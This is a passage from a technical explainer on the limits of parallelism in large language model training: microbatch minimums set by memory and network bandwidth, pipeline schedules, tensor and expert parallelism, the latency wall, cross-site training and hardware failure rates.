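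In the forward pass, one of the three dimensions is the number of tokens, and the other two are the sides of the weight matrix, or of the piece of it that the chip holds. The equation then gives the minimum number of tokens per pass, meaning one microbatch's trip through the model and back:

| Weight matrix on the chip | Minimum tokens per pass |
|---|---|
| 16,384 × 16,384 | 310 |
| 4,096 × 4,096 | 350 |
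| 2,048 × 2,048 | 420 |
| 896 × 896 | 900 |
| 598 × 598 or smaller | No number is enough |

For large matrices, the minimum approaches 299 tokens. It is almost the same at 16-bit precision, because each number takes twice as many bytes and the arithmetic is half as fast. *How To Scale Your Model* (2025), a set of notes on the textbook of the same name, gives 295 tokens.

The backward pass needs more tokens because, for every microbatch, the chip has to read the running gradient total, add to it and write it back. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that this requires at least 591 tokens per pass on an H100 at 16-bit precision, compared with 401 on the older A100 and 278 on the still older V100. Storing the totals in 32 bits would double the H100's minimum to about 1,200. The minimum could fall to 16 tokens if the chips' small on-chip memories held all the weights and gradients, but that would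 require spreading each replica over very many chips.

The trend has paused with Blackwell. A B200 has about 2.3 times the arithmetic rate of an H100 and about 2.4 times the memory bandwidth (8 terabytes per second), so its minimum is slightly lower, at around 560 tokens.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the minimum applies to the tokens that reach each expert. The 2-trillion-parameter model sends each token to 10 of 512 experts. A GPU working alone on 8,192 tokens would average only 160 per expert, too few for efficient arithmetic. Expert parallelism pools the tokens of 64 GPUs, which gives each expert about 10,240.

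### Network bandwidth

Replicas must also combine their gradients. Each replica receives the others' contributions to its own slice of the gradient, adds them up, and then collects the finished slices from the others. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that each replica receives 2(R − 1)/R words per parameter per update, where R is the number of replicas and a word is one number. With many replicas, this is about two words, or 4 bytes in 16-bit precision.

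The exchange can overlap with the backward pass, which takes about four floating-point operations per parameter for each token. For a model with P parameters on a chip with arithmetic rate F and link bandwidth W, the exchange stays hidden if

4 × P × tokens / F ≥ 4 × P / W, so tokens ≥ F / W

Model size cancels out because a larger model has more gradients to send, but also proportionally more arithmetic to do while sending them.

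The relevant bandwidth depends on how the chips are connected. In an eight-GPU H100 server, the GPUs can first add up their gradients over the fast links inside the server. The server then sends only one combined copy through its eight network connections, which together carry 400 gigabytes per second. *GPUs for LLMs*, a blog post on these calculations, divides the H100's 990 TFLOP/s by that figure and gets a minimum of 2,475 tokens per GPU per update. The links inside the server carry 450 gigabytes per second per GPU, which gives a minimum of 2,200. Both minimums are several times the one set by memory bandwidth.

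Fully sharded data parallelism requires more communication, because each chip must gather the weights for the forward pass and again for the backward pass, then distribute the gradients. Fan and colleagues put the total at 1.5 times the volume of an ordinary gradient exchange. The extra transfers can overlap with the forward pass, so the minimum is still F/W, but it applies to every microbatch. If an H100 processes its share in four microbatches and gathers the weights across the slower network each time, it needs about 10,000 tokens per update instead of 2,475.

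Fan and colleagues avoid most of this overhead by dividing the attention and other shared weights among 64 GPUs in the same rack. The repeated gathering then uses the rack's fast links, and only the final gradient sums cross the network between racks, once per update.

They do spread the expert weights across racks to save memory. For these, their paper compares the time a matrix multiplication takes with the time needed to gather its weights. The two are equal when

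tokens per expert = bytes per weight × (1 − 1/r) × F / (2 × W)

where r is the number of GPUs that share an expert's weights. Suppose a GPU multiplies at 2,000 TFLOP/s and gathers 8-bit weights from eight GPUs at 100 gigabytes per second. Each expert then needs about 8,750 tokens per pass, close to the 10,240 in the 2-trillion-parameter model. The software also starts gathering an expert's weights one full block of the model in advance, so the transfer can overlap with other work too.

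### Faster chips on slower links

The network minimum is F/W, so a chip that gains speed without gaining bandwidth needs more tokens. The table shows this for three Nvidia systems at 16-bit precision, with one chip per replica. It takes the useful batch to be 25 million tokens, an estimate that assumes 15 trillion training tokens, 20% extra data, and the batch-size laws of Zhang and Bergsma. The bandwidth figures for the Blackwell systems come from *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026), a set of personal notes.

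| | H100, 8-GPU servers | B200, 8-GPU servers | GB200, 72-GPU racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak TFLOP/s per GPU | 990 | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| Network bandwidth of the whole server or rack, GB/s | 400 | 400 | 3,600 |
| Minimum tokens, memory | 591 | 560 | 560 |
| Minimum tokens, links inside the server or rack | 2,200 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Minimum tokens, network outside it | 2,475 | 5,625 | 625 |
| GPUs that a batch of 25 million tokens can supply | 10,100 | 4,400 | 10,000 |
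| Their combined peak rate, million TFLOP/s | 10 | 10 | 22.5 |

Replacing H100s with B200s in ordinary servers cuts the maximum number of GPUs by more than half, but the run can go just as fast. The maximum number of chips is B × W/F, so their combined arithmetic rate is B × W, which does not depend on the speed of each chip. A developer already at this limit with 10,100 H100s would gain no speed by switching to the same number of B200s unless the network also improved.

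The GB200 system solves this problem by adding up the gradients of 72 GPUs before they leave the rack. The network outside then hardly matters, and the links inside the rack become the bottleneck. These links carry 900 gigabytes per second in each direction, twice as much as those in an H100 server. NVIDIA lists the same speed for the GB300, as 1.8 terabytes per second counting both directions.

The table's minimums are too high because they use peak rates, which no chip sustains in training. Training in 8-bit precision raises the minimums, because it roughly doubles the arithmetic rate while developers usually still exchange gradients in 16 or 32 bits. If a rack system gathers 8-bit weights for every microbatch and sends back 16-bit gradients, the minimum for its internal links rises from 2,500 to about 3,750 tokens per pass.

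Actual speeds also suggest that the minimum has gone up since the H100. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that GB200 and GB300 systems process tokens about three times as fast per GPU as H100 systems, while the links inside the rack are only twice as fast. NVIDIA (2026) reports that the next generation, Vera Rubin, is up to twice as fast as Blackwell Ultra, the GB300's generation, in the MLPerf training benchmark. At twice the speed, it would also need links twice as fast to keep the minimum from rising again.

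When a replica splits the weights among several chips, the network minimum applies to the replica as a whole, because each chip handles only part of the model but processes all of the replica's tokens. An H100 with its own 50-gigabyte-per-second network connection needs about 19,800 tokens per update whether its replica has 8 chips or 80, which is 2,475 tokens per chip with 8 and about 250 with 80. A batch of 25 million tokens could therefore supply about 1,260 such replicas, and the number of chips would depend on how finely the developer can divide the model. Context parallelism does not reduce the minimum per chip in this way, because chips that share only a sequence still have to exchange gradients for all the weights.

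### Signs of too small a microbatch

The simplest test is to enlarge the microbatch while keeping the batch the same. If the GPUs then process more tokens per second, the microbatch was too small. Fan and colleagues did this on 256 GB300 GPUs with a shortened version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a mixture-of-experts model, and sequences of 4,096 tokens:

| Method | One sequence per pass | Two sequences per pass |
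|---|---|---|
| Sharded weights, gathered for every pass | 601 TFLOP/s | 944 TFLOP/s |
| Pipeline, no repeated gathering | 743 TFLOP/s | 698 TFLOP/s |

With sharded weights and 4,096 tokens per pass, the GPUs ran at 64% of the speed they reached with 8,192, even though 4,096 is above the calculated minimum of 3,750. That calculation assumes that links run at full speed and communication overlaps perfectly with arithmetic, so the practical minimum is higher.

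At one sequence per pass, the pipeline was faster than the sharded method, so small matrices alone cannot explain why the sharded method was slow. Its repeated gathering of weights is the more likely reason. The pipeline slowed down with larger microbatches, partly because it needs many microbatches to keep all its stages busy.

Memory limits the size of the microbatch. With sharded weights, increasing it from one sequence to two raised memory use from 169 to 247 gigabytes per GPU.

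A profiler, which records what each chip is doing, can show the problem more directly. A common sign is exposed communication, which is time a GPU spends communicating while it has no computation running. In another test of the DeepSeek model, 80% of the time spent gathering weights in the backward pass was exposed with Nvidia's earlier software, which made each block of the model wait until all its weights had arrived. With the new software, each matrix multiplication waits only for its own weights, and the exposed share fell to 20%. Better scheduling can therefore reduce the minimum work per chip on the same hardware.

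Communication time can also be exposed because GPUs wait for the last one in their group to start. On 512 GPUs with the earlier software, the exposed time varied from 390 to 932 milliseconds between updates, and this waiting accounted for nearly all of the difference. More tokens per GPU may hide such a delay without removing its cause.

### From tokens per chip to a number of chips

When each chip has far more than the minimum work, spreading a batch over more chips slows each one only slightly. NVIDIA lists two tests of a 509-billion-parameter model with the same batch of 1,440 sequences, one on 1,280 H100s and the other on 3,840. Each replica had 180 sequences per update in the first test and 60 in the second. The speed per GPU fell by 10%, from 473 to 426 TFLOP/s, so three times as many GPUs processed the batch 2.7 times as fast.

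Fan and colleagues went much closer to the limit. They tested the 2-trillion-parameter model with a batch of 12,288 sequences of 8,192 tokens, divided among 6,144 or 12,288 GB300s. With 6,144 GPUs, each processed two sequences one after the other and reached 1,156 TFLOP/s. With 12,288, each processed one sequence and reached 1,060 TFLOP/s, 8% less. The microbatch was the same size in both tests, so most of this loss probably comes from work that a GPU does once per update, such as the final gradient exchange and the optimizer's calculations.

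The larger test shows that 8,192 tokens per GPU can be enough on this hardware, but its batch contained 100.7 million tokens, four times the 25 million estimated for a run on 15 trillion tokens. Under the Cerebras law, a run with that batch size would need about 85% more data than one with small batches. The law may not apply exactly, because the test used the Muon optimizer and a mixture-of-experts model, and Fan and colleagues measured only speed at this scale.

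They also report that the speed per GPU fell by only 2% between 4,096 and 12,288 GPUs. The batch grew with the number of GPUs, from 33.6 to 100.7 million tokens, so this result does not show how many GPUs a fixed batch can support. At 8,192 tokens per GPU, a batch of 25 million tokens is enough for about 3,050 GPUs with one-chip replicas. Context parallelism could double that to 6,100 by halving each GPU's share to 4,096 tokens, but the DeepSeek model lost more than a third of its speed with that few tokens per GPU.

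## How many chips each replica can use

At 8,192 tokens per GPU, a batch of 25 million tokens is enough for about 3,050 one-chip replicas. If each replica were a pipeline of 16 chips, the basic formula would give 16 times as many chips, or 48,800. But with only one microbatch per update, 15 of the 16 chips in each replica are idle at any moment, so the 48,800 chips would finish an update no sooner than 3,050 chips that each held the whole model. All 48,800 could take part in the run, but it is a common mistake to treat that number as the maximum number of useful chips.

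Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive the idle time from the last stage of the pipeline, a stage being one of these groups of layers. In the forward pass, the last stage waits PP − 1 steps for its first microbatch and then works for m steps. The backward pass mirrors this, so the idle share of the time is

(PP − 1) / (PP − 1 + m)

For the batch of 25 million tokens, with 8,192 tokens per microbatch and 16 stages, the formula gives:

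| Microbatches per replica (m) | Idle share | Replicas | Chips | Fully busy chips that would do the same work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 3,050 | 48,800 | 3,050 |
| 16 | 48% | 191 | 3,050 | 1,570 |
| 64 | 19% | 48 | 760 | 620 |

Giving each replica more microbatches keeps its chips busier, but the same batch can then supply fewer replicas. In every row, the chips together do no more work than 3,050 fully busy chips would. On this simple schedule, pipelining can make a large model fit in memory, but it cannot speed up a run whose microbatches are already at their smallest efficient size.

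### Schedules with less idle time

An interleaved schedule gives each chip several separate pieces of the model instead of one continuous piece. If three chips hold a model of 12 blocks, the first could take blocks 1, 2, 7 and 8, the second blocks 3, 4, 9 and 10, and the third blocks 5, 6, 11 and 12. Each microbatch then passes through the chips twice, and the last chip can start after four blocks instead of eight. With PP stages, i pieces per chip and m microbatches, where m is at least PP, the idle share falls to (PP − 1) / (PP − 1 + i × m). For 16 stages and 16 microbatches, using four pieces per chip reduces the idle share from 48% to 19%, the same reduction as using 64 microbatches without interleaving.

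Interleaving requires more communication, because microbatches cross from chip to chip about i times as often. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), which proposed the schedule, reports up to 10% more throughput than earlier schedules with similar memory use. However, interleaving doesn't reduce idle time in a pipeline with a single microbatch. The last chip has to wait after each round for the microbatch to come back, so each of 16 stages is still idle 94% of the time.

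*Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (Qi, Wan and colleagues, 2024) went further by splitting the backward pass in two. One part computes the gradient for a layer's input, which the previous stage needs before it can continue. The other part computes the gradient for the layer's weights. No chip needs that gradient until the update, so chips can compute it when they would otherwise be idle.

One of their schedules cuts the idle time to a third of the usual amount without raising peak memory use. Another, ZB-H2, also starts more forward passes at the beginning and removes the idle time completely if the forward pass and both parts of the backward pass take equally long. ZB-H2 needs nearly twice the activation memory and, according to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, at least 2 × PP − 1 microbatches, which is 31 for a pipeline of 16 stages.

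The schedule also requires a change to the weight update. Developers usually measure the length of the whole gradient before each update so they can shorten the gradient if it is too long, which makes every stage wait for all the others. Qi and colleagues let each stage update its weights using partial information, then undo the update in the rare cases where the complete measurement shows it was wrong. In their tests, the losses were bit-for-bit identical to those on the standard schedule.

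They measured the gain on up to 32 A100 GPUs. With a 14.6-billion-parameter model on 16 GPUs, one per stage, and 64 microbatches, the standard schedule processed 1.49 samples per GPU per second. A schedule with almost no idle time, which a search algorithm had found, processed 1.83 but used 51 gigabytes of memory instead of 32. The standard schedule therefore ran at 81% of the speed of the nearly idle-free one, which is what the idle formula predicts:

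| Microbatches, with 16 stages | Standard schedule's speed relative to the nearly idle-free one | Prediction of the idle formula |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 77% | 76% |
| 64 | 81% | 81% |
| 128 | 89% | 90% |

The minimum of about two microbatches per stage comes from theory, as all of these tests used at least three. In practice, the forward pass, input gradients and weight gradients also take different amounts of time to compute. Attention adds arithmetic to the first two but not to the weight gradients, so the postponed weight-gradient work fills less of the idle time. If time is proportional to arithmetic, the operation counts in the paper imply that ZB-H2 leaves a fraction s / (6h + s) of the usual idle time, where s is the sequence length and h is the model's width. For a width of 16,384, that is 8% with sequences of 8,192 tokens but about 90% with sequences of a million tokens. Runs on very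 long sequences would therefore need more microbatches or a different schedule.

DeepSeek developed the DualPipe schedule for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. Microbatches enter the pipeline from both ends, and the chips exchange data for some microbatches while computing on others. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) illustrates DualPipe with 8 stages and 20 microbatches, or 2.5 per stage, and notes that the schedule requires two copies of the model's parameters.

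### Why pipeline depth cancels

Since an efficient pipeline needs about two microbatches per stage, PP and m cannot vary independently in the basic formula. Let b be the number of tokens a chip processes in one pass, which is s × u / CP. The formula then becomes

N = B × TP × PP / (b × m)

Setting m to 2 × PP gives

N = B × TP / (2b)

The total number of chips does not depend on the pipeline-parallel degree. Doubling the number of pipeline stages doubles the chips in each replica, but it also doubles the microbatches each replica needs, so the same batch supplies half as many replicas. The total does not depend on the context-parallel degree either, because b is the number of tokens on each chip and no longer depends on where a sequence begins or ends.

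Falcon-180B's layout fits the same relation. If each replica processed 32 microbatches of 2,048 tokens, as assumed earlier, its 8-stage pipeline had four microbatches per stage. The divisor is 4b instead of 2b, and 4,194,304 × 8 / (4 × 2,048) gives 4,096, the number of GPUs in the run. On a zero-bubble schedule, two microbatches per stage would have been enough, so the same batch could have used 8,192 GPUs.

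To turn the formula into a ceiling, b has to be at its minimum, b′, the smallest number of tokens per matrix multiplication that keeps the chip busy:

N = B × TP / (2b′)

At the theoretical minimum of 591 tokens per pass for an H100, a batch of 25 million tokens could supply work for about 21,000 chips per unit of TP. At 4,096 tokens per pass, as in many of NVIDIA's speed tests, the number falls to about 3,050. This is the same as for one-chip replicas with 8,192 tokens, because two passes of 4,096 tokens give each chip the same amount of work.

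Pipeline depth still affects the gradient exchange, which an H100 replica can hide only if it processes about 19,800 tokens per update. With two microbatches of 591 tokens per stage, that takes at least 17 stages. The same exchange limits one-chip replicas to about 10,100 H100s, so a pipeline that deep could double the number of usable chips before any tensor parallelism, provided the chips worked efficiently with such small microbatches. Adding more stages would not increase the number further.

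### Model depth and the number of experts

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph reach the same formula from the dimensions of the model. Let L be the number of blocks and E the number of experts in each block, with E = 1 for a dense model. They assume one pipeline stage per block and place each expert on a separate chip, or on a separate group of chips if tensor parallelism splits it further. A batch of B tokens then gives each expert B / E tokens, which the run divides among the copies of that expert and among 2L microbatches. If every piece has the minimum size b′, the number of copies is

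DP = B / (2 × L × E × b′)

The tensor-parallel degree is the number of efficient blocks that fit in a weight matrix. If the matrix measures d_ff × d_model and the smallest efficient block has sides of d′, then

TP = d_ff × d_model / d′²

Multiplying all the degrees together gives

N = L × E × DP × TP = B × TP / (2b′)

The number of blocks and the number of experts both cancel out of the maximum chip count. A deeper model occupies more chips per copy, but its longer pipeline needs more microbatches, so the batch can support fewer copies. In a model with more experts, each expert receives fewer tokens, so the batch can support fewer copies of each expert.

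The published version of the formula is N = B × P / (4 × L × E × d′² × b′), where P is the number of parameters. Since P = 2 × L × E × d_ff × d_model, the number of blocks (L) and the number of experts (E) cancel, and at a given batch size only wider matrices raise the ceiling. Extra experts would help indirectly if they increased the critical batch size. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume this in their simulations, but the published batch-size laws do not establish it.

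The derivation also assumes that every expert receives the same number of tokens and that each token goes to only one expert. In real runs the load is uneven, so some chips wait for the chips with the busiest experts, and the useful number of chips is lower than the formula gives.

DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so each expert gets eight times as many tokens as it would with one expert per token. But the run can't simply use eight times as many chips, because the attention layers still process each token only once. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat the use of several experts per token as a further form of tensor parallelism, since chips holding different experts have to combine their results for the same token.

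The assumption of one stage per block matters less. Published layouts usually have far fewer stages, but the number of stages cancels out as long as the model fits in memory and the gradient exchange fully overlaps with computation.

### What limits tensor parallelism

When the batch size and the minimum work per pass are fixed, the tensor-parallel degree determines the number of chips. Chips that share a weight matrix have to combine partial results for every microbatch, and this communication limits how small each chip's piece of the matrix can be.

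For each block of the model, a chip with a square piece of side d′ performs 6 × d′² × b′ multiply-accumulates per microbatch, counting both passes, and receives about 8 × d′ × b′ numbers from other chips. If C is its arithmetic rate in multiply-accumulates per second and W is the rate at which it receives numbers, computation and communication take equally long when

d′ = 4C / (3W)

The number of tokens cancels, so larger microbatches cannot compensate for pieces that are too small. The developer needs faster links, a wider model or a lower tensor-parallel degree.

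Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate d′ for whole eight-GPU servers, treating each server as one large chip. For H100 servers on an ordinary InfiniBand network, d′ is about 26,400. Falcon-180B's main weight matrices measure 12,288 × 49,152, which is smaller in area than one d′ × d′ block, so even a model that wide is too narrow to split efficiently between servers.

The links inside a server or rack permit much smaller pieces. The next table applies the same formula to individual GPUs and a model as wide as Falcon-180B, at peak 16-bit arithmetic rates. It also includes developers' usual method, which cuts the matrix into slices along its longer side only. The communication volumes in the paper imply a minimum width of 2C / (3W) for these slices.

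| | H100, 8-GPU server | GB200, 72-GPU rack |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth per GPU inside the server or rack, one direction | 450 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Minimum side of a square piece | 2,930 | 3,330 |
| GPUs the matrix can be divided among, square pieces | 70 | 54 |
| Minimum width of a slice | 1,470 | 1,670 |
| GPUs the matrix can be divided among, slices | 33 | 29 |
| GPUs in the server or rack | 8 | 72 |
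| Limit on TP | 8 | 29 to 54 |

TP is limited by the number of GPUs joined by fast links (the scale-up domain) in the H100 server, and by the width of the model in the GB200 rack. A developer who moves from a domain of 8 chips to one of 72 can therefore raise TP by a factor of roughly four to seven for this model, less than the ninefold increase in domain size.

Faster arithmetic reduces this gain. If the GB200s multiply in 8-bit precision but still exchange partial results in 16 bits, C doubles while W stays the same. The limit then falls to about 14, however the developer splits the matrix. Even that limit assumes that communication overlaps perfectly with computation and that the links run at full speed.

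Developers often keep TP low. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* advises using the smallest degrees of model parallelism that fit in memory. In one test on Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, NVIDIA reduced TP from 2 to 1, spread the experts over 64 GPUs instead of 16, and moved some activations to the host computers' memory. The speed per GPU rose by 15%, from 800 to 920 TFLOP/s, but the test doesn't show how much of that gain came from lowering TP, because NVIDIA made all three changes at once. The advice is also meant to get the most work from a given number of GPUs. A developer who can't add more replicas might accept a lower speed per GPU in order to use more GPUs.

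Experts are usually too small to split efficiently, so mixture-of-experts runs tend to apply tensor parallelism only to the other layers. This still lets several chips share a sequence, but it reduces the number of tokens per expert. For example, if 64 GPUs hold all the experts of one DeepSeek-V3 stage and each GPU processes its own sequence of 4,096 tokens, every expert receives 8,192 tokens per pass on average. With TP = 8 in the attention layers, the same GPUs process eight sequences at a time, and each expert receives an average of 1,024 tokens.

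### Domains of 8 and 72 chips for experts

Expert parallelism also depends on the scale-up domain, because chips have to send tokens to the right experts and collect the results in every mixture-of-experts layer. According to NVIDIA, a GB300's connection to other racks carries 100 gigabytes per second (800 gigabits), one-ninth of what its links inside the rack carry. The ratio is the same for H100 servers, but the GB300's larger domain keeps more of the traffic on the faster links.

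NVIDIA's layouts for DeepSeek-V3 spread the experts over 64 GPUs. On H100s, those GPUs occupy eight servers, and *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* estimates that exchanging tokens would take nearly half of each training step with standard communication software. NVIDIA therefore uses faster software and overlaps the exchange with computation, which takes extra memory. On GB200s, all 64 GPUs fit in one rack, so this overlap is unnecessary. The main bottleneck is then the host processors, which cannot issue instructions fast enough to keep the GPUs busy.

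Even with a large domain, racks still have to communicate so that replicas can combine their gradients. NVIDIA reports that GB300s kept 98.5% of their speed on DeepSeek-V3 when it scaled from 256 to 1,024 GPUs, so the slower network between racks evidently handled the gradients at that scale. But NVIDIA does not give the batch sizes, so the result does not show that a fixed batch could give the additional GPUs enough work.

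### Counting expert-parallel chips once

Because expert parallelism normally reuses the chips that run the attention layers, a mixture-of-experts run has two correct counts, one for each kind of layer:

N = TP × CP × PP × DP

N = ETP × EP × EDP × PP

In the second line, EP is the expert-parallel degree, ETP is the number of chips that share one expert (usually one), and EDP is the number of copies of each expert. Both lines give the same total.

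The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a training run on 2,048 H800 GPUs with 16 pipeline stages, 64-way expert parallelism and no tensor parallelism, so each stage had 128 GPUs. These worked as 128 data-parallel replicas in the attention layers and as two groups of 64 in the expert layers, where each group held a full set of that stage's experts. The total can be calculated as either 16 × 128 or 16 × 64 × 2. Multiplying 16 × 128 × 64 would give 131,072, which is 64 times too many, because the expert layers use the same GPUs as the attention layers.

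Two of NVIDIA's test layouts give the same result:

| Run | Count for attention layers | Count for expert layers | GPUs | Result if EP is multiplied in as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 on H800s | PP 16 × DP 128 | PP 16 × EP 64 × 2 copies | 2,048 | 131,072 |
| DeepSeek-V3 on GB300s | PP 4 × DP 64 | PP 4 × EP 64 × 1 copy | 256 | 16,384 |
| Qwen3-235B on GB300s, sequences of 131,072 tokens | TP 4 × CP 4 × PP 4 × DP 2 | PP 4 × EP 32 × 1 copy | 128 | 4,096 |

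In the Qwen3 test, the experts were spread over 32 GPUs even though the data-parallel degree was only 2, because experts can also be placed on chips that share a sequence or a weight matrix in the attention layers. *MoE Parallel Folding* (2025) gives a smaller example in which eight GPUs run attention with TP = 2, CP = 2 and DP = 2, then hold one expert each. Switching between the two arrangements only requires treating the pieces of sequences as one collection of tokens. In a test on Mixtral 8x7B, an earlier mixture-of-experts model, the loss over 40 billion tokens closely followed that of NVIDIA's previous software.

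In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's derivation, DP corresponds to EDP, which was 2 in DeepSeek's run, not to the attention layers' 128 replicas. Anyone who puts a published data-parallel degree into the derivation's product has to leave out the expert factor.

With the chips counted correctly, NVIDIA's DeepSeek-V3 test on GB300s was far below its maximum size. Its batch contained 8,192 sequences of 4,096 tokens, so each of the 64 replicas processed 128 microbatches, or 32 per stage. At two microbatches per stage, the same batch could supply 4,096 GPUs instead of 256, with 16 copies of each expert and the same number of tokens per expert in every pass. Neither the batch nor the experts prevented a larger test.

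## Checking step time, latency and hardware failures

A batch can contain enough work for a given number of chips, and those chips can still be too slow to finish the run in three months. A run on D tokens makes D/B updates, so a run of length t leaves each update

t × B / D

A model that needs 15 trillion tokens with small batches would need about 20% more, or 18 trillion, with batches of 25 million tokens. That is 720,000 updates, so finishing in 90 days would allow 10.8 seconds for each.

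In that time the chips have to perform about 6 × P × B floating-point operations, where P is the number of parameters. Suppose the run uses 10,100 H100s at 40% of their peak rate, which is the most H100s this batch can supply with work if each replica is one chip. An update takes 3.8 seconds for a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 seconds for one with 400 billion. The smaller model passes the check. Training the larger one would take just over four months, so its developer has to use more chips, either by splitting each replica across several chips or by enlarging the batch and wasting more data.

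### The latency wall

An update takes at least 4 × L × latency, because each of the L blocks requires four successive matrix multiplications. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume a latency of 9 microseconds per multiplication, which gives a minimum of 3.6 milliseconds for 100 blocks. The run above has 3,000 times that long for each update, so latency does not limit the number of chips it can use.

Larger models use up this margin because they train on more data. At the compute-efficient ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, D is 20 × P. If the batch stays the same, a model ten times as large needs ten times as many updates, and each gets a tenth of the time. The largest model that can still finish is the one whose available time equals the minimum:

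t × B / (20 × P) = 4 × L × latency

P = t × B / (80 × L × latency)

With a batch of 4 million tokens, 100 blocks and 90 days, P is about 430 trillion parameters. Training would take 2.2 billion updates and about 2 × 10^31 floating-point operations, roughly 600,000 times as many as training a 400-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. Epoch AI calls this limit the latency wall.

Adding chips cannot move the latency wall, because processing a smaller piece of a matrix still takes 9 microseconds and the updates still have to run one after another. A larger batch does not help either once it is well past the critical size. A developer could move the wall by training on fewer than 20 tokens per parameter, but Epoch AI considers this implausible because the same compute would produce a worse model.

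The remaining inputs have a large effect:

| Change to the example | Minimum time per update | Largest model, trillion parameters | Floating-point operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 ms | 430 | 2.2 × 10^31 |
| 200 blocks | 7.2 ms | 220 | 5.6 × 10^30 |
| Useful batch of 25 million tokens | 3.6 ms | 2,700 | 8.7 × 10^32 |
| Latency of 0.9 microseconds | 0.36 ms | 4,300 | 2.2 × 10^33 |

The compute changes with the square of each input, because a larger model also trains on more tokens. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph therefore trust their estimate only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

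A run at the wall would also leave most of its chips idle. The fastest schedule sends each replica's data through the blocks in one piece, so while one block is being computed, the chips that hold the others wait. An efficient pipeline with one block per stage needs about 2 × L microbatches, and each stage performs six multiplications per microbatch, including those for the weight gradients, so an update takes at least 12 × L × latency, or 10.8 milliseconds in the example. With this pipeline, the largest model is a third as large and takes a ninth of the compute. Limited bandwidth would reduce utilization well before that point.

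### Where the 9 microseconds come from

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph timed multiplications of smaller and smaller matrices on an A100, using Nvidia's standard software library. The time stopped falling at about 4.5 microseconds because of fixed overheads such as starting the program that does the multiplication. The chips also have to exchange results. A single message over an InfiniBand network takes about 1 microsecond, and combining results among the eight GPUs of a server takes about 10 microseconds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allowed 9 microseconds for the multiplication and the exchange together.

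That may be somewhat low for current hardware. If a chip spends 4.5 microseconds on the multiplication and then 10 on the exchange, the minimum update takes 5.8 milliseconds and the largest model has about 270 trillion parameters. Exchanges between many servers can take longer. With one method in Nvidia's communication software, the delay grows with the logarithm of the number of servers, although Epoch AI notes that a different network layout could avoid this.

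Newer chips have done little to reduce latency. According to Epoch AI, it improved more slowly between 2017 and 2024 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph regard 0.9 microseconds as a generous lower bound for anything like present technology, since a single memory access takes a large fraction of that time. Nvidia's 72-GPU racks let more chips exchange results over a single hop, but each chip still needs time to start its program.

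The same delay also wastes more arithmetic on a faster chip. In 9 microseconds, an H100 at its peak 16-bit rate could multiply two square matrices with sides of 1,650, while a B200 could multiply two with sides of 2,160. Any smaller multiplication takes less time than the delay, so the chip has to wait. Fixed delays can therefore slow a run long before it reaches the wall, as they did in NVIDIA's DeepSeek-V3 tests on GB200s, where the host processors could not issue instructions fast enough.

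### Training across distant sites

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a signal takes at least 0.5 milliseconds to cover 100 kilometres and 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000. Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus* reports that some buildings in Meta's Prometheus cluster, centred on New Albany, Ohio, are more than 100 kilometres apart. Meta also plans to connect regions hundreds of kilometres apart, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*.

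How much distance slows a run depends on what data the sites exchange. If each site holds complete replicas, the sites combine gradients only once per update. The usual exchange has two phases, so it adds at least 1 millisecond when sites are 100 kilometres apart and 10 milliseconds at 1,000 kilometres. Overlapping the exchange with computation cannot hide all of this delay, because the backward pass finishes the first layer's gradients last and the next update starts with that layer. But 10 milliseconds on each of 720,000 updates adds only two hours to a three-month run.

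Splitting weight matrices between sites would be far slower. The chips would have to combine results after each of the 400 successive multiplications, which adds 0.4 seconds per microbatch at 100 kilometres and 4 seconds at 1,000 kilometres. At 1,000 kilometres, three microbatches processed one after another would exceed the 10.8 seconds available for an update. Hardwareluxx reports that Meta tries to keep the most time-critical communication within local networks and uses the links between buildings selectively.

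At the latency wall, even exchanging gradients between sites 1,000 kilometres apart would raise the minimum update time from 3.6 to 13.6 milliseconds and reduce the largest model from 430 trillion parameters to about 114 trillion.

For present runs, link capacity is a more practical concern than delay. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes a network in which a building's local network can typically send about 4.5 times as much traffic as its links to the connecting layer can carry. Long cables also require switches with large buffers. At 800 gigabits per second, a port sends 100 megabytes during the 1-millisecond round trip over 100 kilometres, and the receiving switch needs room for that much data because it keeps arriving after the switch signals the sender to pause.

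### Failures and restarts

Hardware failures reduce the time in which the chips make progress. They do not appear in the formula for N because they do not change how much work a batch contains. In a basic synchronous run, one failed chip stops all the others because its share of the gradient is missing. The operators, or their software, then replace the chip, reload the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights and the optimizer state), and repeat the work done since it was saved.

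Meta recorded 47 planned and 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of failures*. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unexpected interruptions, and the GPUs' memory caused another 72. On average, the run had an unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours, or one per 50,700 GPU-hours. At the same rate per GPU, a run on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every 30 minutes, and a run on a million GPUs every 3 minutes.

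A constant failure rate per chip is a rough assumption. *Clockwork.io Introduces A New Class of Fault Tolerance* (2026), a press release from a company that sells recovery software, cites Meta research that puts the mean time to failure at 7.9 hours for 1,024 GPUs and 1.8 hours for 16,384. That is one failure per about 8,100 GPU-hours at the smaller size and 29,500 at the larger.

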